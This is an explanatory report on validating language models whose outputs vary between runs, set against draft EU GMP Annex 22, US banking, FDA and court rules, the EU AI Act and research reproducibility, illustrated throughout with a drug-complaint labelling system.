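# Validating language models where the same input must give the same output

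## What it means for a language model to give the same answer twice

A large language model is a program that continues text, answering a question or instruction piece by piece. Companies now use these models for jobs that ordinary software used to do or that nobody had automated. In regulated fields such as medicines and banking, a company has to show that a computer system does its job before relying on it, and the documented evidence is called validation. Much validation practice assumes that the same input will produce the same output, which seemed so natural that people seldom wrote it down. Language models often produce different outputs from the same input.

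A drug manufacturer might use a language model to label each product complaint "serious" or "not serious" and give a one-sentence reason. If the model labelled a complaint "serious" on Monday and "not serious" on Tuesday, when an employee submitted exactly the same text, most people would call that a fault. Fewer would if the label had stayed the same and only the wording of the reason had changed.

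### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, units of text that are a word or part of one, and it has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the user can usually set. The sum in the denominator runs over every token on the list, so the probabilities add up to one. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, while raising it spreads the probability out.

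Suppose the model is about to write the first word of its label, and only two tokens, "serious" and "not", have any real chance of being chosen. The scores below are invented, but a real model does the same arithmetic.

| Complaint | Logit of "serious" | Logit of "not" | Probability of "serious" at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 6.0 | 2.0 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
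| Borderline case | 3.0 | 3.2 | 40.1% | 45.0% | 47.5% |

At any of these temperatures, the clear case nearly always gets the right label, while the borderline case is close to a coin toss. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts that setting usually picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

However the software picks a token, it adds that token to the text, and the model scores the whole list again with the longer text as its input. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process as a loop. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one changed token can alter everything after it.

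Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero for their September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". The runs produced 80 different texts in total, and the most common appeared only 78 times. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found a similar pattern in 1,000 answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini to one prompt, all started from the same random seed. Most tokens were the same every time, but a small minority of positions varied, some with five or more different tokens.

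The order in which the complaint model writes its answer therefore matters. If it writes the label first, a later difference between runs in the reasons can't change the label. If it writes the reasons first, an early difference, such as "the patient reported mild dizziness" instead of "the patient reported dizziness", is already in the text when the model scores "serious" and "not", so it can affect the label.

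The same input can get different answers for three reasons. The software may draw each token at random according to its probability, so a borderline complaint can get different answers on different runs. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also depend on how many other users' requests the server computes in the same batch, which occasionally changes the result when two tokens are almost equally probable. Finally, the provider may change the model or its servers without telling anyone. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists such unannounced changes among the obstacles to repeating research.

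### Validation, acceptance criteria and change control

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines validation as objective evidence that software's specifications match what users need and that its requirements "can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA wrote the guidance for medical devices but considered its principles applicable to any software. The guidance lists complaint handling among the functions whose software a device maker must validate. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, the FDA has since replaced the section on production and quality-system software and kept the rest.

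To judge the evidence, a company needs an acceptance criterion, which is a threshold set before testing. For the complaint system, the criterion might be that the model labels at least 98 of 100 known serious complaints "serious". The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, tells manufacturers to write such criteria into the test plan and to record and investigate any result that misses them. Changing the threshold afterwards requires a scientific justification.

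Change control covers what happens after approval. Annex 15 defines it as a formal system in which qualified people review any proposed or actual change that might affect a validated system and decide what must be done to keep it validated. The EU's separate annex on computerised systems, quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, allows changes only in a controlled manner under a defined procedure. FDA also insists on change control, and its recall data support this. It traced 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of those, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect.

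These habits make sense for software that always gives the same output for the same input. In its 2002 guidance, the FDA observed that it is easy to make "thousands of program copies that function exactly the same as the original", but hard to get the original right. If a conventional program labels a test complaint "serious" once, it will do so tomorrow and on every copy, so a single pass stands for all later runs of that input. Only a change to the program or its environment can change the result, and change control exists to catch such changes, so testing and change control together cover the whole life of the system.

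Neither a passed test nor change control is enough by itself to validate a language model. The model can give different answers to the same input, and a test run samples only one of them. If it correctly labels a complaint "serious" in nine runs out of ten, it will pass a single test 90% of the time and three tests in a row 73% of the time. Change control can't cover a model change that the provider never announced.

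Drug manufacturers have an older method for validating things that vary, developed for manufacturing processes. Two batches of tablets are never identical, and Annex 15 does not require them to be. The manufacturer makes a number of batches under routine conditions, normally at least three in a row, to establish the normal range of variation and show that the product keeps meeting its specification. FDA's phrase about requirements that "can be consistently fulfilled" doesn't, on its face, call for identical outputs from software either. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either software validation or process validation, because it is software whose output varies somewhat as a manufacturing process's does.

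### Five senses of "reproducible"

People who disagree about whether a model is reproducible often mean different things by "reproducible". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separates three requirements, each with its own test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) has a slightly different set of three, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) has two. Together they give five requirements that matter for validation, ordered roughly from strict to loose.

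The strictest sense is bitwise identical computation, in which every number the server stores during one run equals the corresponding number in the other, to the last digit. People who read the complaint labels never see those numbers. If the logit of "serious" for the clear case in the table is 6.0000 on Monday and 6.0001 on Tuesday, the two runs are not bitwise identical, but greedy decoding will still pick the same word. Writers use the term loosely. Verma's "bitwise replay", for example, means that the output tokens match, which is the next strictest sense.

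Identical text means that every character of the answer matches. Verma requires this only for jobs such as tracing a bug or a forensic audit. It also matters when another program reads the output. If the manufacturer's complaint database requires a line to start with "Serious" and instead gets "This complaint is serious", the database may lose the complaint, even though a person would understand both versions.

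Two outputs give the same decision if their labels match, even if the wording differs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured matching decisions separately from matching text in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, and counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed. On a task about humorous edits to band and film names, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce the same text all ten times for any of them. A validation test that compared text would have failed the model on every question, while one that compared answers would have passed it on nearly all. On college mathematics, however, the same model's answers agreed for only half the questions, so consistency on one task does not guarantee consistency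 on another. Longer outputs also agreed less often, in both the option chosen and the wording.

The models in that study are now old, but more recent work also finds that text varies more often than decisions, and that decisions still vary. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that outputs differed as strings 1% to 7% of the time, while a second model acting as referee judged more than 99% equivalent in meaning. The complaint system's job is closer to those in two other studies, where the decision itself changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models give verdicts repeatedly at temperature zero, and found flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, with a rate of 50% on one question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model to assign labels, and two reruns of an identical set-up agreed with the original on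 96.7% and 93.3% of outcome labels. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the labels considerably more. Two customers can likewise report the same defect in different words, and none of the five senses covers that case, because all five start from an identical input.

A looser requirement is that the output distribution stay the same. An output distribution is the set of answers a model can give to an input, with the probability of each. Suppose the borderline complaint had a 45% chance of being labeled "serious" when the manufacturer approved the system. If the chance is still 45% today, the system is reproducible in this sense, even though two runs may give different labels. If the chance has fallen to 30%, the system is no longer reproducible in this sense, and a single run can't reveal the drop.

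Running a complaint several times with sampling can show how firmly the model labels it. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police incident logs, a model classified each passage five times at a temperature of 0.7 to separate the passages it labelled firmly from those near a decision boundary. For the complaints in the table above, five runs at T = 1 would all agree about 91% of the time on the clear complaint and about 7% of the time on the borderline one. Greedy decoding removes this signal. With the scores in the table, it would label the borderline complaint "not serious" on every run, and the manufacturer would not see that the model gave the other label a 45% probability. The main objection in *Stochastic CHAOS* to treating exact repetition as the goal is that a repeated answer can look stable and harmless while a good part of the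 probability lies on answers that conflict with it.

Stable totals are weaker evidence of consistency than a stable distribution of answers for each complaint. Verma ran mathematics problems through a model with and without prefix caching, which lets the server reuse work on text that several requests share. With Qwen3-8B, the text changed on 46.9% of problems, but overall accuracy moved by only a tenth of a percentage point, because 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% went from wrong to right. At those rates, about 15 of every 1,000 complaints would newly get the wrong label and about 14 would newly get the right one. The monthly accuracy figure would barely change, because the 14 corrections would nearly offset the 15 new errors.

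In the last sense, a past output can be traced and explained from records, even if a new run would give a different one. If an inspector asks in October why a complaint was labelled "not serious" in March, the manufacturer can look up the complaint, the instruction, the model version, the model's full answer and the name of the employee who checked it. *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents discriminate, follows this principle. Anyone can recompute its published figures byte for byte from the stored record of 7,909 decisions, even though the one model the researchers ran themselves returned different actions for identical requests at temperature zero.

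Meeting the stricter senses does not ensure that a manufacturer can account for its past answers. A manufacturer could run the model on a server that repeats every calculation to the last digit, yet have nothing to show the inspector because it kept no record of which version and instruction it used in March. Another could get a differently worded answer every time it asks and still account for every label it ever acted on.

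## The European medicines rule that asks for identical outputs

In July 2025 European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, a new part on artificial intelligence for the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft makes explicit the assumption that a validated system repeats itself. It would allow only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs in critical work, and would exclude language models from that work. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working under the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the text with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that regulators expect companies exporting medicines to the EU to meet its GMP rules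 wherever their factories are, so the annex could also affect manufacturers outside Europe.

### Which models the draft admits

PIC/S's *Annex 22* supplements Annex 11, the existing annex on computerised systems. It covers models that learned their function from data and that manufacturers use in "critical" applications. These models must be static, meaning that their parameters (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed during use. Their output must also be deterministic, meaning that a model will, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs".

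Models that might give different outputs for the same input fall outside the annex's scope, and the annex also states that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The drafters apply the same exclusion and prohibition to generative AI and large language models by name. They use "should" for nearly every duty in the document, so the word is no softer here than in the clauses on testing.

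The condition concerns outputs, so a model can meet it without bitwise identical computation. The wording is otherwise open to dispute, because the glossary defines "static" but neither "deterministic" nor "output". For a model that sorts photographs of tablets into "accept" and "reject", the output is plainly the decision. For the complaint model, it could be the label alone or the label with its sentence of reasons, and a model can repeat the label alone far more reliably. The word "might" makes the test strict on either reading. A model that gave the same answer in every trial would still fail if it could give another. No number of trials can rule that out, so the proof would have to come from how the system computes its answers.

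Suppose a manufacturer could prove that its language model was a fixed version running on a server that always gave the same output for the same input. The model would then be both static and deterministic. The sentence that excludes language models opens with "Following the above", which suggests that the drafters excluded them because they took them to be probabilistic. On that reading, the exclusion would not cover a language model whose output never varied. But the sentence makes no exception for such a model, so an inspector who applied it as written would reject any language model in a critical application.

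### Where complaint labelling would fall

An application is critical if it has "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". The draft gives predicting and classifying data as typical tasks, but it lists no critical applications, does not mention complaints and does not define "critical" in its glossary. In its consultation response, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that the draft does not explain what makes an impact direct, and warned that companies might therefore interpret the term too cautiously. It also objected to having only two classes of application, since risk comes in degrees, and pointed to international guidance that already sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

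The complaint system has to be classified by the consequences of its errors. If its label decides which complaints the manufacturer investigates at once, a wrong "not serious" could leave a dangerous batch on sale for longer. On any ordinary reading, that is a direct impact on patient safety, so a language model could not be used for the job. European inspectors also treat the sorting of such reports as a safety matter. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) includes updates to the inspectors' own procedures for classifying reports of suspected quality defects and issuing rapid alerts.

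The draft's structure counts against any claim by the manufacturer that the model's impact is only indirect because an employee approves every label. The annex covers only critical applications, yet clauses 3.3 and 10.5 set duties for models whose output a person uses to make a decision. Those clauses would apply to almost nothing if having a person make the decision were enough to make an application non-critical.

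Other uses of the same model are more likely to count as non-critical. For example, employees might read every complaint and assign the label themselves, then use the model to tidy the wording of a summary for an internal newsletter. For permitted, non-critical uses of language models, the draft's only firm requirement is that qualified and trained people always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. The annex's other principles "may be considered where applicable".

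Employees who approve each output can still miss a consistent error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that classified deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the team compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool scored events low when it did not find words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account, and it gives no error rates. Requiring identical outputs would not have prevented the fault, because the tool made it consistently.

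### What an admitted model would have to show

The remaining clauses apply in full only to deterministic models in critical uses. They also matter for language models, because they are the obvious starting point if regulators decide to allow probabilistic models in those uses.

As under Annex 15, the manufacturer must set its acceptance criteria before testing. The drafters also want a subject matter expert, someone who knows the process the model will be used in, to define them. The criteria can differ between subgroups, such as complaints about injections and complaints about tablets. For a classifier, the drafters suggest measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of truly serious complaints that the model labels "serious", and specificity is the share of the others that it labels "not serious".

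Under clause 4.3, the criteria can't be lower than the performance of the old process. If the manufacturer's employees now catch 97 of every 100 serious complaints, a criterion of 95 would be too low. The manufacturer therefore has to know how well its employees do. Drapeau argues, without offering a survey as evidence, that most organisations have never measured this. Either way, the complaint team would need a checked sample of its past labels before it could write a criterion.

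The test data must represent the whole range of inputs, including rare ones. Both the full set and each subgroup must be large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft doesn't give a number. If the model labels 98 of 100 known serious complaints correctly, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. If a subgroup has only 20 complaints and the model labels them all correctly, its true rate could still be as low as 83%. A test set can therefore be large enough overall but have subgroups too small to meet this requirement.

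The manufacturer must also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, and must investigate and justify any failure to meet the criteria. The records would matter more for a language model than for the models the drafters had in mind, because if a model's answers vary, an employee could rerun a failed test until it passed, and only a complete record of the runs would reveal it.

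Under the draft, test data must not have been used to train the model. Drapeau considers this impossible to prove for a language model trained on a huge collection of text that the manufacturer can't inspect. The objection is valid for published material, but the draft allows the manufacturer to collect test data after training has ended. Complaints that arrive after the provider has released a fixed version of its model can't have been in that version's training data. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test with new complaints for every new version.

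Under Clause 9, the system should log a confidence score for each classification, and the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. For the complaint model, the natural score is the probability of the label. With a threshold of 90% at T = 1, the clear complaint in the earlier table would pass at 98.2%, while the borderline one, at 55.0% for "not serious", would go to an employee. Drapeau objects that a language model's token probabilities do not measure whether its statements are true. That is a strong objection to using them for free text, but for a one-word label the manufacturer can test whether labels with a probability of about 90% are right about 90% of the time.

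### Changes after approval

Before a model goes into operation, the manufacturer must put the model, the system around it and the whole process it is used in under change control. If the manufacturer decides not to retest after a change, it must fully justify that decision. Change control also covers physical objects that the model takes as input, so a new bottle shape could require a review of a model that inspects bottles.

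Besides the recording of known changes, clause 10.2 requires the manufacturer to have "effective measures" to detect any unauthorised change. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own servers might compare the stored file with the approved copy, but it has no file to compare when a provider runs the model. According to Drapeau, the provider can alter the model's parameters, the standing instructions it adds to each request, the safety filters, and the supporting hardware and software. Although the provider has authorised its own update, the manufacturer, which is responsible for the validated system, has not.

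The identical-output condition supports the duty to detect changes, though the draft does not make the connection. With a deterministic model, the manufacturer could submit the same complaints every week and treat any different answer as proof that something had changed. Otherwise, it would need statistics to distinguish a real change from chance variation.

Two further clauses require regular monitoring of the model's performance and of whether its inputs still fall within the range the manufacturer tested. Complaints about a newly launched inhaler, for example, could fall outside that range. If the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the person's reviews. Depending on the risk, this can mean checking every output. ISPE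 thought that was too prescriptive and proposed automated monitoring that would call in an expert only when results looked abnormal.

### The consultation and the 2026 workshop

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. ISPE asked the regulators to allow probabilistic models, generative AI and language models in critical applications, given rigorous evaluation and a risk-based justification. EMA (2026) reports that industry associations asked at a February 2026 meeting for a more flexible approach that could include language models in critical uses, and that the regulators replied that they had no position yet. By then the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that the inspectors had finished reviewing the comments and that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies.

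The regulators began to reconsider the identical-output condition. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters' key task was to decide whether the rule could be based on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a manufacturer could reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic. Whether the complaint system was allowed would then depend on the harm a wrong label could do and on the safeguards in place.

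EMA held an expert workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and on the second the drafting group met privately to review what it had heard. EMA's web page for the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions, including "How could we accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models in Annex 22?" Many of the others concerned guardrails, which are checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and how a manufacturer can keep track of changes when a cloud supplier runs the system. None of the questions concerned ways of making a language model repeat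 its outputs.

The invited experts included academics and other regulators, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry and professional associations, including ISPE, as leading the presentations on all six topics. The questions show that EMA was willing to consider a change. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may not last, though EMA has not said so.

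### The position in December 2026

In February 2026 EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. The inspectors' work plan set the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, in parallel with revisions of Annex 11 and the documentation chapter. The inspectors may also have to wait for Annex 11, which drew around 2,900 comments and was still under review in the spring.

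Annex 22 is not yet in force. Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. The inspectors' last scheduled meeting of the year was on 25 and 26 November, so a final text may already be with the Commission. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but by early December it does not appear to have published one, or a revised draft, so the July 2025 wording appears to be the latest public version. A manufacturer that let a language model label complaints today would not breach Annex 22, but it would still have to validate the system under the existing annexes. If the exclusion survives into the final text, the manufacturer might have to stop using the model for that task in 2027.

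## What banking, medical, court and research rules ask for

Draft Annex 22 is unusual in making identical outputs a condition of use. US regulators of banks, medicines and medical devices, the EU's general law on AI, and the US courts all call for reliable systems, but mostly in the form of performance that stays within known limits and records that let someone trace a past answer. A language model can meet both expectations even if its wording varies between runs.

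### US banking

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 and 2017 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, so the guidance covers programs that can be wrong even when they work as designed.

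Under the guidance, validation checks "whether models perform as expected". Much of the work is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 of them should default. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, and if results stay outside them, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. It also keeps monitoring the model after approval, because products, clients and markets change. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

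The 2011 guidance on model risk does not require a model to return the same estimate twice. A credit-scoring formula normally does so anyway, and an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, describes the guidance as built for deterministic statistical models. But a bank only has to show that its model performs well over many cases, which is a looser requirement than a stable output distribution, as Verma's experiment with prefix caching illustrates.

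The agencies left generative AI out of the guidance, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), saying that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies might need a different approach. Unlike the European drafters, the US agencies did not prohibit the technology they excluded. A bank may use a language model for important work, and its own risk management should determine the controls.

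The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. American Banker expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests and monitors generative AI. It also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance.

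In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the government's new term for AI. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out.

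The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A bank that used a language model to label customer complaints would therefore need stronger controls if the labels determined who got a refund than if they only set the order in which an employee read the complaints.

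According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework lets a bank adapt validation to a model's non-determinism and to the bank's reliance on models that someone else continuously updates. The bank may set monitoring thresholds according to how much variation it expects, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events matters for complaints, where a good average could hide a dangerous case the model missed. The framework sets no enforceable requirements either, so a bank can learn from it what an examiner might ask but not how much evidence would be enough.

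Rules on models bought from vendors are also under revision. The three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

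### US medicines and medical devices

The most direct US requirement for the drug manufacturer's complaint system comes from the FDA's drug manufacturing regulations. The quality control unit must review every complaint that involves a possible failure of a drug to meet its specifications, and must decide whether to investigate. The manufacturer must also keep a written record of each complaint. A language model could sort the complaints by urgency, but its "not serious" label could not replace review by the unit's staff.

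Under the FDA's software assurance guidance, which replaced part of its 2002 validation principles in 2025, a device maker identifies what the software is for and whether its failure could foreseeably compromise safety, then chooses testing and records in proportion to the risk. Low-risk software may need only informal testing, while high-risk software needs a more rigorous plan. Software that decided which device complaints to investigate would probably be high-risk. The maker would have to show that the software's decisions were reliable, but not that it gave its reasons in the same words each time.

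#### Validating a process whose output nobody can fully check

Device regulation has its own version of the process validation that Annex 15 describes for medicines. A company that packs sterile instruments in heat-sealed pouches validates the sealing process because it can't test the strength of every seal without destroying them all.

Until February 2026, the FDA's regulation required device makers to validate any process whose results later inspection and testing could not fully verify. The FDA has since adopted an international standard, ISO 13485, as the core of its device quality rule. The standard requires validation of production and service processes whose output the company cannot or does not verify, so that defects would show up only in use. Validation must show that the process can "achieve planned results consistently". The company must set acceptance criteria in advance, keep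 records, approve changes and define when to repeat the validation. It must also use statistical techniques, with a rationale for its sample sizes, "as appropriate", so statistics are usual but not always required.

Engineers normally validate such a process in three stages. They confirm that the equipment is installed correctly, then run it at the limits of its settings, such as the lowest and highest sealing temperatures it will use. Finally, as with batches of tablets, they run it under ordinary conditions for long enough to cover different shifts, operators and material lots. The FDA's 2011 process validation guidance for drugs also recommends monitoring the process for as long as the product is made, understanding where variation comes from, and controlling it in proportion to the risk.

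The sample size depends on the claim the company wants to make. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that at least 99% of seals are sound. If exactly 99% are sound, the chance that n randomly chosen seals all pass is 0.99^n. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so testing 299 seals with no failures supports the claim. If the plan allows one failure, the company needs to test 473 seals. The company has to choose the plan before it tests, because adding more seals after a failure would lower the real confidence below 95%.

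The same arithmetic works for a language model whose answers vary from run to run. If the manufacturer draws 299 complaints at random from those known to be serious, runs each once and gets "serious" every time, it can be 95% confident that the model catches at least 99% of such complaints. The measured rate already includes the effect of choosing tokens at random, just as the rate for seals includes the effect of small variations in heat and pressure. However, the model could catch 99% of serious complaints overall and still label a particular one "serious" only 45% of the time.

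The analogy is limited because complaint handling is not a production process, so the standard's requirements for validating quality-system software fit it better than the clause on sealing and sterilising. A company also decides when to change its own sealing machine, but not when a provider changes a language model it rents.

#### AI evidence and planned changes

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Under the draft, a company defines the question the model helps answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses risk based on how much the model's output influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. One of the FDA's examples is a model that alone decides which trial participants can go home after receiving a drug with a life-threatening side effect.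 The model's influence and the potential harm are both high, so the FDA would expect strong evidence.

The company then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The evidence concerns performance in a defined use, and the draft does not require identical outputs. The draft would not cover a system that helped staff work faster without affecting patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. It could cover the complaint system if the manufacturer used the labels as evidence of a drug's safety in a submission to the FDA.

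Medical devices that contain AI can have a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the FDA explained in final guidance in December 2024. When a maker applies to sell a device, it describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing each one, and the effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The changed device may give different answers from the old one, but it must meet the performance requirements set out in the protocol. An unannounced update by an outside provider would not qualify, because the maker would have neither described the change nor tested it beforehand.

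### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or act as safety components of certain regulated products, including medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This consistency requirement applies to levels of performance, not individual outputs. Providers must state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

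Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, and whoever holds them must generally keep them for at least six months. They help people trace what the system did, but Article 12 doesn't require the same input to give the same output. GMP rules require many medicines records to be kept for longer than six months.

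A company can build a high-risk system on a language model if the whole system meets these duties. The drug manufacturer's system probably would not have to meet them, because labelling product complaints is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a bank that used a language model to help score loan applicants would.

Under the Act's original schedule, most of the high-risk duties started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Unless that proposal has become law, the duties for the listed uses already apply.

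### US courts

In court, the question of whether a model gives repeatable answers usually comes up when an expert witness relies on one. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A method can have a known error rate even if its answers vary from run to run.

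In a 2016 report on forensic methods such as fingerprint matching, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said methods should be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. However, it defined the first two as obtaining the same result "with known probability". By that definition, a model that labelled the same complaint "serious" in 97 of 100 runs could be acceptable if someone had measured that rate and it was high enough for the purpose. The report advised the government but did not set a legal test, and the Justice Department rejected some of its conclusions.

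A New York court took a stricter view in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, to check a calculation of investment losses. The expert could not remember the prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge asked Copilot the same question about an investment's value on three court computers and got about $949,071, about $948,210 and a little over $951,000. The judge thought that any variation at all called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

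The three answers differed by only about 0.3%. That might be tolerable in an estimate of damages, but it is much harder to excuse in a calculation with one right answer, which a spreadsheet would get every time. The missing prompt was the more serious fault, because without it nobody could examine how the expert's own figure was produced. A state trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but a company that offers a model's output as evidence should expect the opposing side to try the same experiment.

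Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a model's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered this way to the same reliability requirements, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee opened it for comment in August 2025 and closed comments in February 2026. After that, it still needed approval from the Judicial Conference and then the Supreme Court, so it could take effect no earlier than December 2027, if at all.

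### Research that uses language models

Researchers have a more direct interest in repetition, because other people should be able to repeat a study and reach the same finding. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by 22 researchers, collects evidence that this rarely works at present. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Five is a small sample, but the other thirteen could not be run because their materials were incomplete, not because the models chose tokens at random.

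The guidelines therefore focus mostly on records. Researchers should report the model version and settings, the prompts, the software around the model, and the session logs. The prompts matter because formatting choices alone can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Researchers should also include an open model for comparison, because a later team can run the same downloaded file, while a company may have changed or withdrawn a model it offers only as a service. Each item is a requirement or a recommendation depending on the type of study, but the 22 researchers cannot enforce the guidelines unless a journal or conference adopts them.

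Labelling complaints corresponds to what they call annotation, in which a model applies categories from a fixed guide. They ask researchers to validate a model's output against human judgement, and the studies they cite suggest how the manufacturer might do so. Ahmed and colleagues tested six models on ten annotation tasks and found that the models agreed with people most on tasks where the models agreed with one another, and did poorly on tasks where people often disagreed. Before faulting the model for labelling a borderline complaint inconsistently, the manufacturer should therefore find out how often two trained employees would give it the same label. Huang and colleagues had three models label reviews of mobile apps and accepted a label only when a majority chose it. This did slightly better than the best single model, although voting can't correct a mistake that all three models make.

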